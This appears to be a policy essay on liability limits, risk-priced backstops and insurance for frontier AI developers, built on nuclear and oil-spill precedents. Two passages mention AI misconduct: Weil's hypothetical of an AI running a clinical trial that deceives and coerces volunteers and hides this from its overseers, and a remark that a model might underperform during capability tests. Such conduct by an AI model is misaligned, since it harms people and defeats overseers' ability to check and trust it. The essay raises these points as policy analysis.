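Publishing the estimates in full would be harder for AI than for rockets, because a detailed scenario for attacking a power grid could help someone carry out the attack. The regulator could publish the threshold, the rule for combining expert answers and the value it places on each kind of harm, but show the most sensitive scenarios only to outside reviewers with security clearance.

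Because the tests rank models better than they measure losses, the regulator could also put each model in one of a few bands rather than set an exact figure. The developer might bear the first $1 billion, $5 billion or $20 billion of losses, depending on the band. Two experts who disagreed about whether a model's maximum probable loss was $40 billion or $400 billion would put it in the same band. They would need to settle such disagreements only for models near a boundary.

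## Scaling the retention to computing power or another measure of hazard

A regulator could tie the retention to a physical quantity that rises with danger instead of estimating losses. Ideally, the quantity would be hard to disguise and measurable before any accident. American law uses heat output and nearby population for small nuclear reactors, and tonnage for ships. The usual candidate for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

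Suppose the retention were $1 billion for every 10^26 training operations, a rate invented for illustration. A startup that used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its first model would bear the first $3 billion of a loss, even if it had no revenue. Giving the model away would not lower that amount. A laboratory owned by an advertising company would have the same retention as an independent rival that used as many operations.

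### Reactor power and the people nearby

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can require reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity to carry less than the $500 million of insurance that large reactor sites carry. Arceneaux and colleagues list the reactor's type, size and location among the factors the commission may consider. The commission's rule, eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, sets fixed amounts of $1 million to $2.5 million for the smallest reactors. For the rest, it requires $185 of cover for each kilowatt of heat the reactor may produce, multiplied by a population factor between 1 and 2.

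The factor depends on the population within a circle around the reactor. The circle's radius in miles equals the square root of the reactor's heat output in megawatts. Each town or district in the circle contributes its population divided by the square of its distance from the reactor in miles. If these contributions total 1,000 or less, the factor is 1. It rises with the total in steps of 0.2 and reaches 2 when the total exceeds 9,000.

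A reactor that produces 200 megawatts of heat has a base amount of 200,000 × $185, or $37 million, and a circle with a radius of about 14 miles. If the circle contains a town of 40,000 people 4 miles away and a city of 150,000 people 10 miles away, the town adds 2,500 to the total and the city adds 1,500. The factor is then 1.4, and the required cover is $51.8 million. If the town were only 2 miles away, the factor would be 2 and the required cover would be $74 million, the most the rule can require. In either case, the government pays roughly the next $500 million of damage.

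Applying this formula doesn't require estimating the probability of an accident, because the heat output is in the reactor's licence and the population is in the census. But the dollar amounts can go out of date. The $74 million cap equals the most cover that nuclear insurers offered in 1966, an amount that Arceneaux and colleagues put at $584 million in 2019 dollars.

The formula also favours plants made of many small reactors. NuScale Power designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), one policy of at most $74 million would cover all six, because the rule requires only the highest amount that any one reactor at the site would need. A single reactor with the same total output would need $500 million of insurance and could also owe about $166 million to the industry layer. NRC staff called this a potential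 inequity in a 2011 paper, and in 2025 the agency was still studying higher cover for small reactors. A developer could exploit a compute rule in the same way, by training several specialised models and selling them as one product. To prevent this, the law would have to add up the compute of models that work together.

### Tonnage and double hulls

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 limits what a shipowner must pay for a spill, and the limit rises with the ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume. A federal fund, financed mainly by a tax on oil, can pay cleanup costs and damages above the limit, so the limit works much like a retention. For tankers of more than 3,000 tons, Congress first set the limit at $1,200 per ton or $10 million, whichever was greater. In 2006 Congress raised the rate to $3,000 per ton for single-hull tankers but only $1,900 for double-hull tankers, which are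 less likely to leak after a collision. At those rates, the owner of a 50,000-ton tanker would bear up to $150 million if it had a single hull, or $95 million if it had a double hull.

Tonnage is a crude measure of hazard because it doesn't reflect the route or the crew. The Act partly makes up for this by removing the limit if the owner caused the spill through gross negligence or broke a federal safety rule. An AI law could similarly make a developer pay above its retention if it skipped a required test.

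The Act also requires regular increases in its liability limits to account for inflation. The Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* raised the limits to reflect price rises since 2019 and describes the increases as necessary to preserve the Act's deterrent effect.

### Who the law covers and how much they bear

Lawmakers already use compute to decide which AI developers to regulate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

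Neither the California law nor the EU law uses compute to set how much a developer pays. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that the California law does not focus on assigning liability for harm and limits financial penalties to $1 million. That limit is the same whether training a model took 2 × 10^26 operations or a hundred times as many. The EU's maximum fines for these models depend mainly on the company's worldwide revenue.

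These laws are therefore weak support for using compute to set a retention. A developer whose harmless model is covered by a reporting law by mistake has to write some unnecessary reports, but the same mistake in a retention based on compute could cost a developer or the public billions of dollars.

A threshold would also be a bad way to set the size of the retention. If a developer owed the first $1 billion of losses once its training run reached 10^26 operations, and nothing below that, it could escape the whole retention by stopping the run 1% short. If the retention were proportional to computing power, stopping 1% short would lower it by only $10 million.

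### Friedman's formula for sharing the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one frontier firm caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would have to pay the rest, in shares based on their compute. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay claims that a failed insurer owed.

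Each firm's share would depend on its estimated risk, calculated from inputs such as compute, AI revenue and parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model). Friedman compares this with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and charges banks using formulas that combine financial and risk measures. Friedman's shorter version of the proposal, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, mentions only compute and revenue.

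Suppose a developer causes $30 billion of damage but can pay only $12 billion, and three rivals share the remaining $18 billion. Neither article gives weights for the formula, so this example weights compute and revenue equally.

| Rival | Share of the rivals' compute | Share of their AI revenue | Share of the bill | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 60% | 55% | $9.9 billion |
| Second | 40% | 20% | 30% | $5.4 billion |
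| Third | 10% | 20% | 15% | $2.7 billion |

In this version the formula has no effect on the firm at fault, which pays until it has nothing left. Friedman says that this rule probably deals with moral hazard most cleanly, but warns that the firm might be close to a safety breakthrough when it fails, or that its staff and technology might pass to a less careful owner. The rivals could instead start paying once the loss exceeds a fixed sum or a percentage of what the firm at fault can pay, or when an official decides. They could also lend the firm the money. Any catastrophe insurance the firm had would raise the point at which the rivals start to pay.

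Compute is better suited to dividing a bill among developers than to setting a retention. Dividing $18 billion requires knowing only how risky each developer is relative to the others. If better training methods made every developer's compute twice as dangerous, their shares would stay the same, but a retention of $1 billion per 10^26 operations would be half as large relative to the danger.

Friedman also expects the formula to reward firms for becoming safer. But with the suggested inputs, a developer could reduce its share only by training with less compute, building smaller models or selling less. Neither the $2 million yearly test nor the shutdown system from the earlier examples would reduce it.

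The stronger incentive in Friedman's plan is for firms to watch one another. Friedman argues that moral hazard could even help, because firms that expected a rival to become reckless would have more reason to put pressure on it. The third rival in the table, with $2.7 billion at stake, would want to know whether its competitors tested their models. But developers keep much of their work secret, so the plan would probably need to give firms a right to inspect one another, or use the safety agreements and outside audits that Friedman suggests.

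### When equal compute is not equally dangerous

A megawatt of reactor heat is probably no more dangerous now than it was in 1960, but AI developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. A developer that needed 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model would need about 5.6 × 10^25 to match it two years later. At $1 billion per 10^26 operations, its retention would fall from $5 billion to about $560 million, although the new model could do just as much harm. Friedman gives a similar warning about safety audits that apply only above a fixed parameter count, even though parameter count is one of the inputs to the proposed formula.

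Distillation, training a small model on a larger one's answers, can cut compute further. If the small model takes only 10^25 operations to train, its retention is $100 million, even if it has learned most of the larger model's dangerous skills. The law could count the larger model's compute too, which would work well when one company owns both. But a developer can distil a rival's model by paying for access and collecting its answers. The developer may not know how much compute the rival used, and the regulator may have trouble proving where the answers came from.

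Compute used after training is harder to account for. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that the capabilities and risks of AI systems increasingly depend on the software around a model and the computing power used to run it. A criminal group might run a thousand copies of a model for a week to look for flaws in a power grid's software, while another customer runs one copy for a minute to plan a dinner. If the developer's retention is based on training compute, it would be the same whichever of these customers bought access.

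Congress could also count the compute used to run models. The retention would then rise even with harmless use, such as requests for cooking recipes, and the regulator would not know its size until the model had been in use for some time. Developers also can't measure how much compute other people use to run downloaded copies.

Even training compute is harder to check than tonnage. A large data centre is difficult to hide, but only the developer's records show which operations went into a particular model. The developer might leave out early experiments or the compute for generating artificial training data. Precise counting rules and audits would help. An error of 20% would also matter much less than the ninefold drop from better training methods.

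### Correcting for better methods and better safeguards

The simplest way to account for progress in training methods is to update the rate. The Coast Guard can use the consumer price index, but an AI regulator would need its own index of training efficiency. Each year it could measure how much compute new models need to match an older model's scores on tests of dangerous skills. If they need a third as much as the older model did, the regulator would triple the rate.

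Under the two-thirds assumption, a three-year delay would leave the rate at 1/27 of the right level. Inflation took more than 50 years to reduce the real value of the nuclear cap to about an eighth. The law should therefore make the updates automatic. The Carnegie Endowment expects regulators to struggle to keep such criteria current. One index may also not be enough, since efficiency could improve faster for hacking than for biology.

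A regulator that had those test scores could use them directly, as the reactor formula uses population. It could multiply the compute-based amount by 0.1 for a model that showed none of the dangerous skills tested, and by 4 for one that could help experts plan an attack on a power grid. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would then have a retention between $500 million and $20 billion. The tests would matter more than the compute, so this approach would resemble the bands based on estimated losses.

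Compute would still be useful as a default. The law could apply the highest multiplier unless the developer showed that its model warranted a lower one, so the regulator could set a retention before it had any test results. The main weakness is that a model might perform below its real ability during testing, which would give its developer too low a multiplier.

Capability tests do not fully account for safeguards. Suppose two developers train equally capable models with the same compute, but one monitors its users closely and the other lets anyone download its model. A formula based on compute and capability gives both the same retention. The equal retention is less unfair than it looks, because the careful developer will probably have to pay it less often. A $5 billion retention is also high enough to make the $2 million test worth buying.

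A discount like the one for double hulls, however, could encourage precautions that only limit the damage. A developer with a $20 billion retention had no financial reason to install the $100 million-a-year shutdown system. If installing the system halved the retention to $10 billion, then at a 1% annual risk the developer would save an expected $100 million a year, just enough to cover the cost.

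The discount would also halve what the developer saves by preventing a catastrophe. But taxpayers would benefit if the system worked, because it would reduce a catastrophe's damage from $100 billion to $40 billion and the government's payment from $80 billion to $30 billion.

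## The case for a very high retention or a priced backstop

Even a $20 billion retention leaves most of a $100 billion catastrophe to the government. Some researchers therefore think a retention of a few billion dollars is the wrong thing to argue about. Gabriel Weil, a Houston law professor, wants developers to stay liable for all the harm they cause, so public money would pay only for what their assets and insurance couldn't cover. Cristian Trout would let the government take on the largest losses but charge each developer for the risk it creates, which would make the size of the retention matter much less.

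### Liability up to everything the developer owns

Releasing a frontier model puts some risk on people who never agreed to use it, and the model's price does not reflect that risk. The standard economic remedy is to make whoever creates a risk pay for the harm. Governments often do this with a tax, but Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers lawsuits. A tax suits carbon dioxide because every ton does about the same damage and nobody can trace a flood to one driver's exhaust. With AI, victims can often trace the harm to a particular system, but nobody can measure in advance how much risk each model adds.

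Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI, although CSIS and Trout both build on it. The Act caps nuclear operators' liability, and regulators make up for this with rules strict enough to keep reactors safe. Nobody knows which rules would keep a very capable AI model safe. Developers therefore need an incentive to find out themselves, and a liability cap removes that incentive for losses above the cap.

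Weil also doubts that liability relief is a good way to encourage innovation. If AI brings benefits that developers cannot charge for, the government can pay for those benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes. A liability cap is a poorly targeted subsidy because it is worth most to the developer whose model is most dangerous.

Relief in exchange for good behaviour would leave a developer little reason to do more than the relief required. California's SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm from a model that a private organisation had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill failed, but Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects similar ones. Under such a law, a developer would probably also choose and pay its certifier, as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their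 securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

A backstop can pay victims without capping the developer's liability. In a 2026 article, Weil accepts public money for harm beyond what insurers can cover, but would give developers no immunity. A law could follow this approach by having the government pay victims and then recover what it can from the developer's remaining assets.

For a developer with $30 billion of reachable assets, a backstop that pays only for losses above $30 billion does not change the incentive to be careful. After a $100 billion catastrophe, taxpayers would give victims $70 billion that they could not have recovered from the developer. This is a strong argument for a very high attachment point.

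But the developer would not become more careful either, because it would still save only $150 million a year by adopting the $300 million safety programme from the earlier example. Weil accepts that court judgments above a company's liquidation value "deter nothing", and proposes two remedies.

### Penalties for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Courts cannot collect damages after such a disaster, so Weil would have them punish developers for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

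Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers. The drug causes 100 of them $100,000 of harm each. A jury then finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which the developer pays as punitive damages of $20 million per victim. Adding compensation for the $10 million of actual harm brings the total to $2.01 billion.

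The jury knows how the system failed, which gives it an advantage over a regulator who must judge the model before its release. But American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let these damages greatly exceed the harm done, whereas here they would be 200 times as large. Weil thinks state courts could change these doctrines, though legislation would be clearer and would come before the first accident.

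The method also works only if near misses are common, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose a system like the one in the clinical trial had only a 10% chance of causing the smaller accident. Before releasing it, the developer would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages, a tenth of the expected cost of the catastrophe. To make the two amounts equal, the jury would have to award $20 billion, which a smaller developer could not pay.

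Developers might also learn to prevent the embarrassing small accidents without making a large one less likely. Weil replies in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts should award these damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger danger. This is sensible, but the jury would then have a second difficult number to estimate. Trout expects the resulting awards to vary so much that a developer might prefer to spend its money on lawyers.

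A backstop law would have to exclude punitive damages. Otherwise, if public money began at $1 billion, taxpayers would pay $1.01 billion of the award in the clinical trial case, and the penalty would lose half its force.

### Insurance as a condition of release

Weil's other remedy is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. To release a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover it or investors to provide enough capital to go without insurance. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil suggested to Filan (2024) that a regulator could base the required amount on the worst harm a model could do.

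Mandatory insurance would subject developers to review by someone more cautious than their founders. A developer whose leaders dismiss catastrophic risk would ignore the threat of a lawsuit, but it could not ignore an insurer that refused to cover it. However, the requirement depends on clear liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably will not make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause without it, since an insurer has little reason to worry about harm for which its client is not liable.

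The FRONTIER Act, which House members from both parties introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Weil wants Congress to amend the bill so that insurers do this work, because an insurer that approves a dangerous model loses money. Fire insurers, which paid when buildings burned, similarly supported the electrical testing laboratory UL when it began in 1894.

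Developers would have difficulty finding enough cover. Weil told Filan that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, although the law review article had assumed that companies could insure up to $1 trillion. Weil would now assume a low limit and raise it for any developer that could buy more. Anthropic also warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance did not even cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

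Investors could add a little more coverage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund, collect a high yield, and lose the money if a defined disaster happens. Developers with better scores on an independent safety index would pay less. At an annual price of 10% to 14% of the amount covered, five developers paying $10 million each could together buy about $350 million to $500 million of protection. The article suggests the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

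Even with a $10 billion policy, the part of a $100 billion loss above the policy limit would be unpriced. Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme catastrophes, because an insurer would go bankrupt before paying for one. Compulsory insurance can therefore make a developer financially responsible for some billions of dollars more, but policymakers need another tool for the rest.

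### Rich firms, small subsidiaries and bankrupt defendants

A very high retention would be easiest for the richest companies to bear. At the 8% premium used earlier, $10 billion of insurance would cost $800 million a year. That is 40% of revenue for a developer that sells $2 billion a year, and 0.2% for a group that sells $400 billion. The group could also insure itself through a captive insurer. Trout warns that if the law allowed this, the largest firms would insure themselves this way and the rest of the industry would have nowhere to buy cover.

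Weil answers that a developer that cannot afford the premium for its own practices should slow down or change them. This is convincing if the premium reflects the danger, but less so if insurers charge a careful startup and a careless one the same price because they cannot tell them apart.

Companies could also respond by holding fewer assets in the entity that bears the liability. If a developer with $30 billion moved its laboratory into a subsidiary with $1 billion, and courts respected the separation, it would cut its expected liability by $290 million a year at a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. Compulsory insurance helps because the insurer owes the same amount however little the subsidiary owns.

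If public money began only after the developer's assets ran out, victims could wait years while a bankruptcy court sold the company's property and ranked its creditors to establish how much it could pay. The government would do better to start paying once losses reached a fixed amount and seek repayment from the developer. It would then carry the risk that the developer's assets turned out to be worth little.

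Trout adds that a liability limit does little harm if it is high enough, because developers' safety efforts probably stop increasing once damage passes some level. That is plausible for cheap tests. But in the earlier example, the $300 million programme broke even only at a $60 billion retention, so that level could be far above any cap now under discussion.

### What a low limit was worth to nuclear operators

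Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated what reactor owners gained from the Price-Anderson Act when it limited liability to $560 million per accident. They fitted a curve giving the probability of each size of loss, using what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the probability of a worst-case loss. Their curve has the same heavy tail as the formula used earlier for AI. They valued the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year before 1982.

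A reply under the same title, *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1998), found that the earlier estimate rested on a misreading of the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten, which leaves $6 million to $15 million. The US Energy Information Administration estimated roughly $30 million in 1991 dollars, or $3 billion a year for the whole industry, in a report quoted by Grist.

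Even $6 million is four times what an average nuclear site now pays in annual premiums, so a free public layer can be worth much more to a company than the insurance beneath it. But the estimates differ by a factor of ten even though the analysts had real premiums and an official accident probability to work from, and anyone pricing an AI backstop today would have neither.

According to Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, Rothwell later concluded that the Act had given the industry no direct subsidy. Without the Act, an operator would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt after a larger accident, so its liability would still be limited to the value of the company.

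If this argument is right, part of the subsidy goes to victims rather than the developer, as the AI example shows. Suppose a free backstop starts at $500 million, and a developer with $30 billion of reachable assets has a 1% annual chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The government's expected payment is $995 million a year. Only $295 million of that relieves the developer, which would otherwise have lost its $30 billion. The other $700 million covers losses that victims would otherwise have borne themselves. Rothwell is right that a cap is worth less to a firm than the expected damage above it, but $295 million a year is still a large subsidy, and it disappears only if the attachment point rises to $30 billion or the government charges for its cover.

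### A fee that falls when the developer takes care

The charge has to depend on what the developer does. In the same example, the $300 million safety programme would cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows what the developer would expect to pay each year, excluding the cost of the programme, under three designs that each have a $500 million retention.

| Design | Expected payment without the programme | Expected payment with it | Yearly saving |
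|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Flat fee of $995 million | $1 billion | $997.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Fee equal to the government's expected payment | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |

Only the developer with the risk-based fee would adopt the programme. The flat fee raises just as much money from a careless developer, but gives it no more reason to take care than a free backstop would.

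In the notation of the earlier accident model, a correct fee is p(x) × (L − R). With its safety spending and expected retention added, the developer's total cost is x + p(x)R + p(x)(L − R) = x + p(x)L. The retention R cancels out, leaving society's total cost. In theory, the developer would therefore choose the right amount of care at any retention it could pay, even zero.

The fee also rewards precautions that only limit damage. A $20 billion retention gave the developer no reason to install the shutdown system, but installing it would lower the yearly fee by $600 million, six times what the system costs. The fee can also influence firms that could never pay for a catastrophe, because they pay it while they are still solvent. It works even for disasters that would leave no government to pay claims, though for those it is only a tax on danger.

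This works only if the backstop is priced accurately. If assessors recognised only half of the improvement from the safety programme, the fee would fall by about $249 million, and the developer would not spend $300 million to save that much. Assessors would have to recognise about 60% of the improvement for the programme to pay for itself.

### How Trout would set the fee

Trout's 2024 paper on uninsurable risks proposes a compulsory programme for any developer that trains a model above a certain level of effective compute, which is the number of training operations multiplied by an estimate of how efficient current methods are. The developer would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover its uninsurable liability. Trout would have the government deal directly with developers, not their insurers, because developers control the danger.

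An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster. A yearly survey, mostly of independent experts, would supply the probabilities. Developers would also answer it, because they know things about their models that outsiders do not.

Trout would reward respondents through the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the other experts will answer. An estimate scores well if it is more common than the experts predicted. Suppose 30% of experts put the risk of a disaster at about 1 in 100, and the average prediction was that 15% would. That answer's information score is the natural logarithm of 30/15, or about 0.69. An answer half as common as predicted would score about −0.69.

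The method works because people's own opinions affect their guesses about everyone else's. An expert who believes the risk is 1 in 100 will usually expect more colleagues to agree than other people expect, and so will expect that answer to be more common than predicted. If most other respondents answer honestly, a respondent gets the highest expected reward by doing the same.

A developer could still gain more by understating the danger to lower its fee. Trout suggests either making the survey rewards very large or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Heavy fines would discourage developers from agreeing to give low answers, and whistleblowers would receive a reward.

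Honest experts can still be wrong, and there have been too few AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. Even if they judge correctly that a precaution halves the risk, they must also get the starting risk roughly right. If they put a true 1% risk at 0.1%, the safety programme would lower the fee by only about $50 million. How their estimates are combined matters as much as it did for the maximum probable loss. A median estimate of 1 in 1,000 gives a yearly fee of $99.5 million for the $99.5 billion public layer, while an average of 1 in 90 gives $1.1 billion. A fee meant to equal the expected cost would normally use the average, which gives the most worried expert a great deal of influence.

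Trout's design has its own gap, because its fee might not reward safety. The paper criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees, which the government set by multiplying a reactor's maximum power by a fixed rate, because they rewarded only building a smaller reactor. Yet it recommends making the AI fee a function of effective compute, and its sample survey question refers to "an AI trained on compute x". If developers with equal compute paid the same fee, adopting the safety programme would not lower it. The scheme therefore needs individualised fees, which the paper also mentions, and the survey would have to cover each developer's tests and safeguards.

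Weil told Filan that if the government could judge a model's danger accurately before release, it might as well decide which models to allow. That goes a little too far, since a fee lets a developer proceed when a model's risks are smaller than its benefits, which officials may not know. But Trout's 2025 article also says that pricing a backstop by risk needs considerable work. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests that insurers could also produce estimates by pricing hypothetical AI disasters, as they do for terrorist attacks.

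Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, which developers underfund because their rivals can copy the results. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money using a formula called quadratic financing. The formula adds the square roots of all the contributions to a project and squares the total. If five developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $25 million, of which the government would pay $20 million. If one developer gave the whole $5 million, the government would add nothing. The formula directs public money to research that several developers think will lower their fees, but they could abuse it by agreeing to support one another's projects.

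### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, who proposed the mutual insurer in September 2026, argue that existing liability law cannot manage the risk alone, because courts are slow and lawyers settle most cases without an expert investigation of what went wrong. The mutual would review incidents itself and pool its members' safety research.

Trout (2025) finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutual insurers. A mutual's members keep any surplus, so they profit from preventing losses, and they understand one another's work better than an outside insurer could. AI developers could lend engineers to their mutual, as nuclear companies lend staff to their own industry's safety programmes. Fierce competition need not prevent developers from sharing an insurer, since many of the largest American law firms share mutuals.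 Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites this precedent in describing how Friedman's shared liability could lead AI firms to do the same.

Suppose five developers each put $2 billion into a mutual, and one of them then causes a $10 billion loss. That firm loses $2 billion, and its four rivals together lose $8 billion. Each rival would therefore have wanted to inspect the firm's safety work beforehand. But the firm itself would bear only a fifth of the loss, so the mutual would have to charge it more for careless work or refuse to cover it.

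If a public layer began above the mutual's $10 billion, the members would have no financial reason to prevent losses above that point. The government could charge the mutual a risk-based fee and let the mutual, which would already be inspecting its members' work, divide the fee among them. The members would then share an interest in persuading the government that the risk was low. Trout would also require any insurer in the scheme to hold a high financial-strength rating, partly so that it could resist pressure from developers to set premiums too low.

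New companies would need protection as well. If the law required catastrophe cover and the mutual were the only seller, five established developers could decide whether a sixth was allowed to compete. The law could require the mutual to admit any developer that met its published standards, and let a regulator overturn a refusal.

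## What developers can pay and whether the loss stays with them

Weil would make developers risk everything they own, while Trout doubts that their limited assets are the main problem. Their disagreement depends partly on how large a loss a developer could pay, and partly on whether it would pass that loss on to others through insurance, contracts and company law. A $20 billion retention works as intended only if the developer has $20 billion and bears the loss itself.

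### Trout's $20 billion test

In the 2025 article, Trout asked whether each leading developer could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion. Trout puts the most insurance any one company can buy at that amount. Using it let Trout test whether insurance could help without guessing how large an AI catastrophe might be.

The conglomerates could easily pay for a large loss, but most startups could not. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the low trillions. The French developer Mistral had revenue of about $30 million a year, and its Canadian rival Cohere about $100 million. Such firms own mainly software, brands and the knowledge of their staff, from which creditors can recover little after a bankruptcy. In California, staff can also take their knowledge to a competitor, because the state does not enforce noncompete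 agreements.

Trout was unsure whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay $20 billion. OpenAI had lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024 and probably didn't have that much cash. Its investors, who had valued it at $300 billion, might have supplied the money, but they might instead have rushed to withdraw and bankrupted it. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, seemed the most likely of the other startups to raise the money, if the accident did not frighten its investors.

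Trout considered xAI safer than its $100 million of annualised revenue suggested, because it controlled a large supercomputer and Elon Musk, the world's richest person, backed it. But shareholders do not normally owe a company's debts, so Musk's fortune would have helped victims only if he had chosen to contribute.

### The same test in late 2026

Anthropic would now pass Trout's test. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments when it filed to sell shares to the public in October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the money on hand at $131 billion. The company then raised $81.3 billion in November, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). If it kept all the proceeds, it has roughly $200 billion, ten times the amount in the test.

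xAI now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion from its own share sale in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

OpenAI is harder to judge because its latest known accounts are for 2025 and became public through a journalist. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue that year at $13.1 billion, its costs at $34 billion and its operating loss at $20.9 billion. OpenAI lost about as much in one ordinary year as Trout's test would have cost it, and it stayed in business. But its investors were paying for growth and might be less willing to pay victims. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to sell shares to the public in 2027, which would give it another source of money.

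| Developer | Size | Money on hand or raised | Could it pay $20 billion at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026; worth about $1.5 trillion | About $200 billion | Yes |
| Alphabet (Google) | Yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions and value in the trillions in 2025 | Announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion | Yes |
| Meta | Yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions in 2025; worth slightly more than Anthropic | Highly profitable in 2025 | Yes |
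| SpaceX (xAI) | Largest stock market debut on record by value | Raised $85.7 billion in June 2026 | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | Revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025; valued at $300 billion in March 2025 | Operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 | Probably, with new investment |
| Mistral | Revenue of about $30 million and value of about $6 billion in 2025 | Raises money privately | Very unlikely |

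Mistral matters because it lets anyone download many of its models. Its 2025 valuation would have to more than triple to reach $20 billion.

These figures weaken the argument that the retention should be low because no developer could pay a high one. Anthropic has enough cash to pay the $60 billion retention at which the $300 million safety programme breaks even. If the law based the retention on what Mistral could pay, it would excuse Anthropic from most of a loss that Anthropic could bear. Mistral could never pay a retention designed for Anthropic.

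A developer's ability to pay can also change quickly. Trout predicted that the startups would end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all. Anthropic's ability to pay went from doubtful to clear in little more than a year, and a collapse in demand for AI could reverse that just as fast.

### From revenue to reachable assets

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year, but the company spends most of its revenue. In the first half of the year, according to Tully, it took in $16.3 billion and had about $3.45 billion left after expenses and investment. At that rate, it would need almost three years to pay $20 billion from this surplus alone.

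Anthropic's market value is much larger but less dependable. In late October, Tully reported an expected value of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. Three weeks later, the company sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Under a retention of 5% of market value, the drop would have cut its share of a loss from at least $90 billion to $75 billion, even though its models were no safer.

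Reported profit would be an even worse guide to what a developer can pay. Anthropic recorded an $80 billion loss for the first half of 2026, mostly because its rising value increased the accounting cost of notes that investors could convert into shares. No comparable amount of cash left the company. Anthropic would have failed a solvency rule based on reported profit even though its revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year.

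A developer's liquid funds, meaning cash and securities it can sell quickly, are a better measure of what it can pay, but other creditors may also have a claim on them. Anthropic's filing lists seven contracts for computing power worth $630 billion, and the company cannot cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at about $800 billion. Anthropic probably has few data centres of its own that victims could claim, since it spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital investment in the first half of the year.

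Suppose a catastrophe drives away a developer's customers and it goes bankrupt with $200 billion left. Victims have won $100 billion in damages, its computing suppliers claim $441 billion, and the law ranks their claims equally. Each creditor receives 37% of its claim, so the victims get $37 billion. If the suppliers can resell most of the computing capacity and claim only $110 billion, the victims get $95 billion. The amount victims can collect therefore depends on the developer's contracts and on bankruptcy law as well as on its cash.

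### What Anthropic's copyright settlement shows

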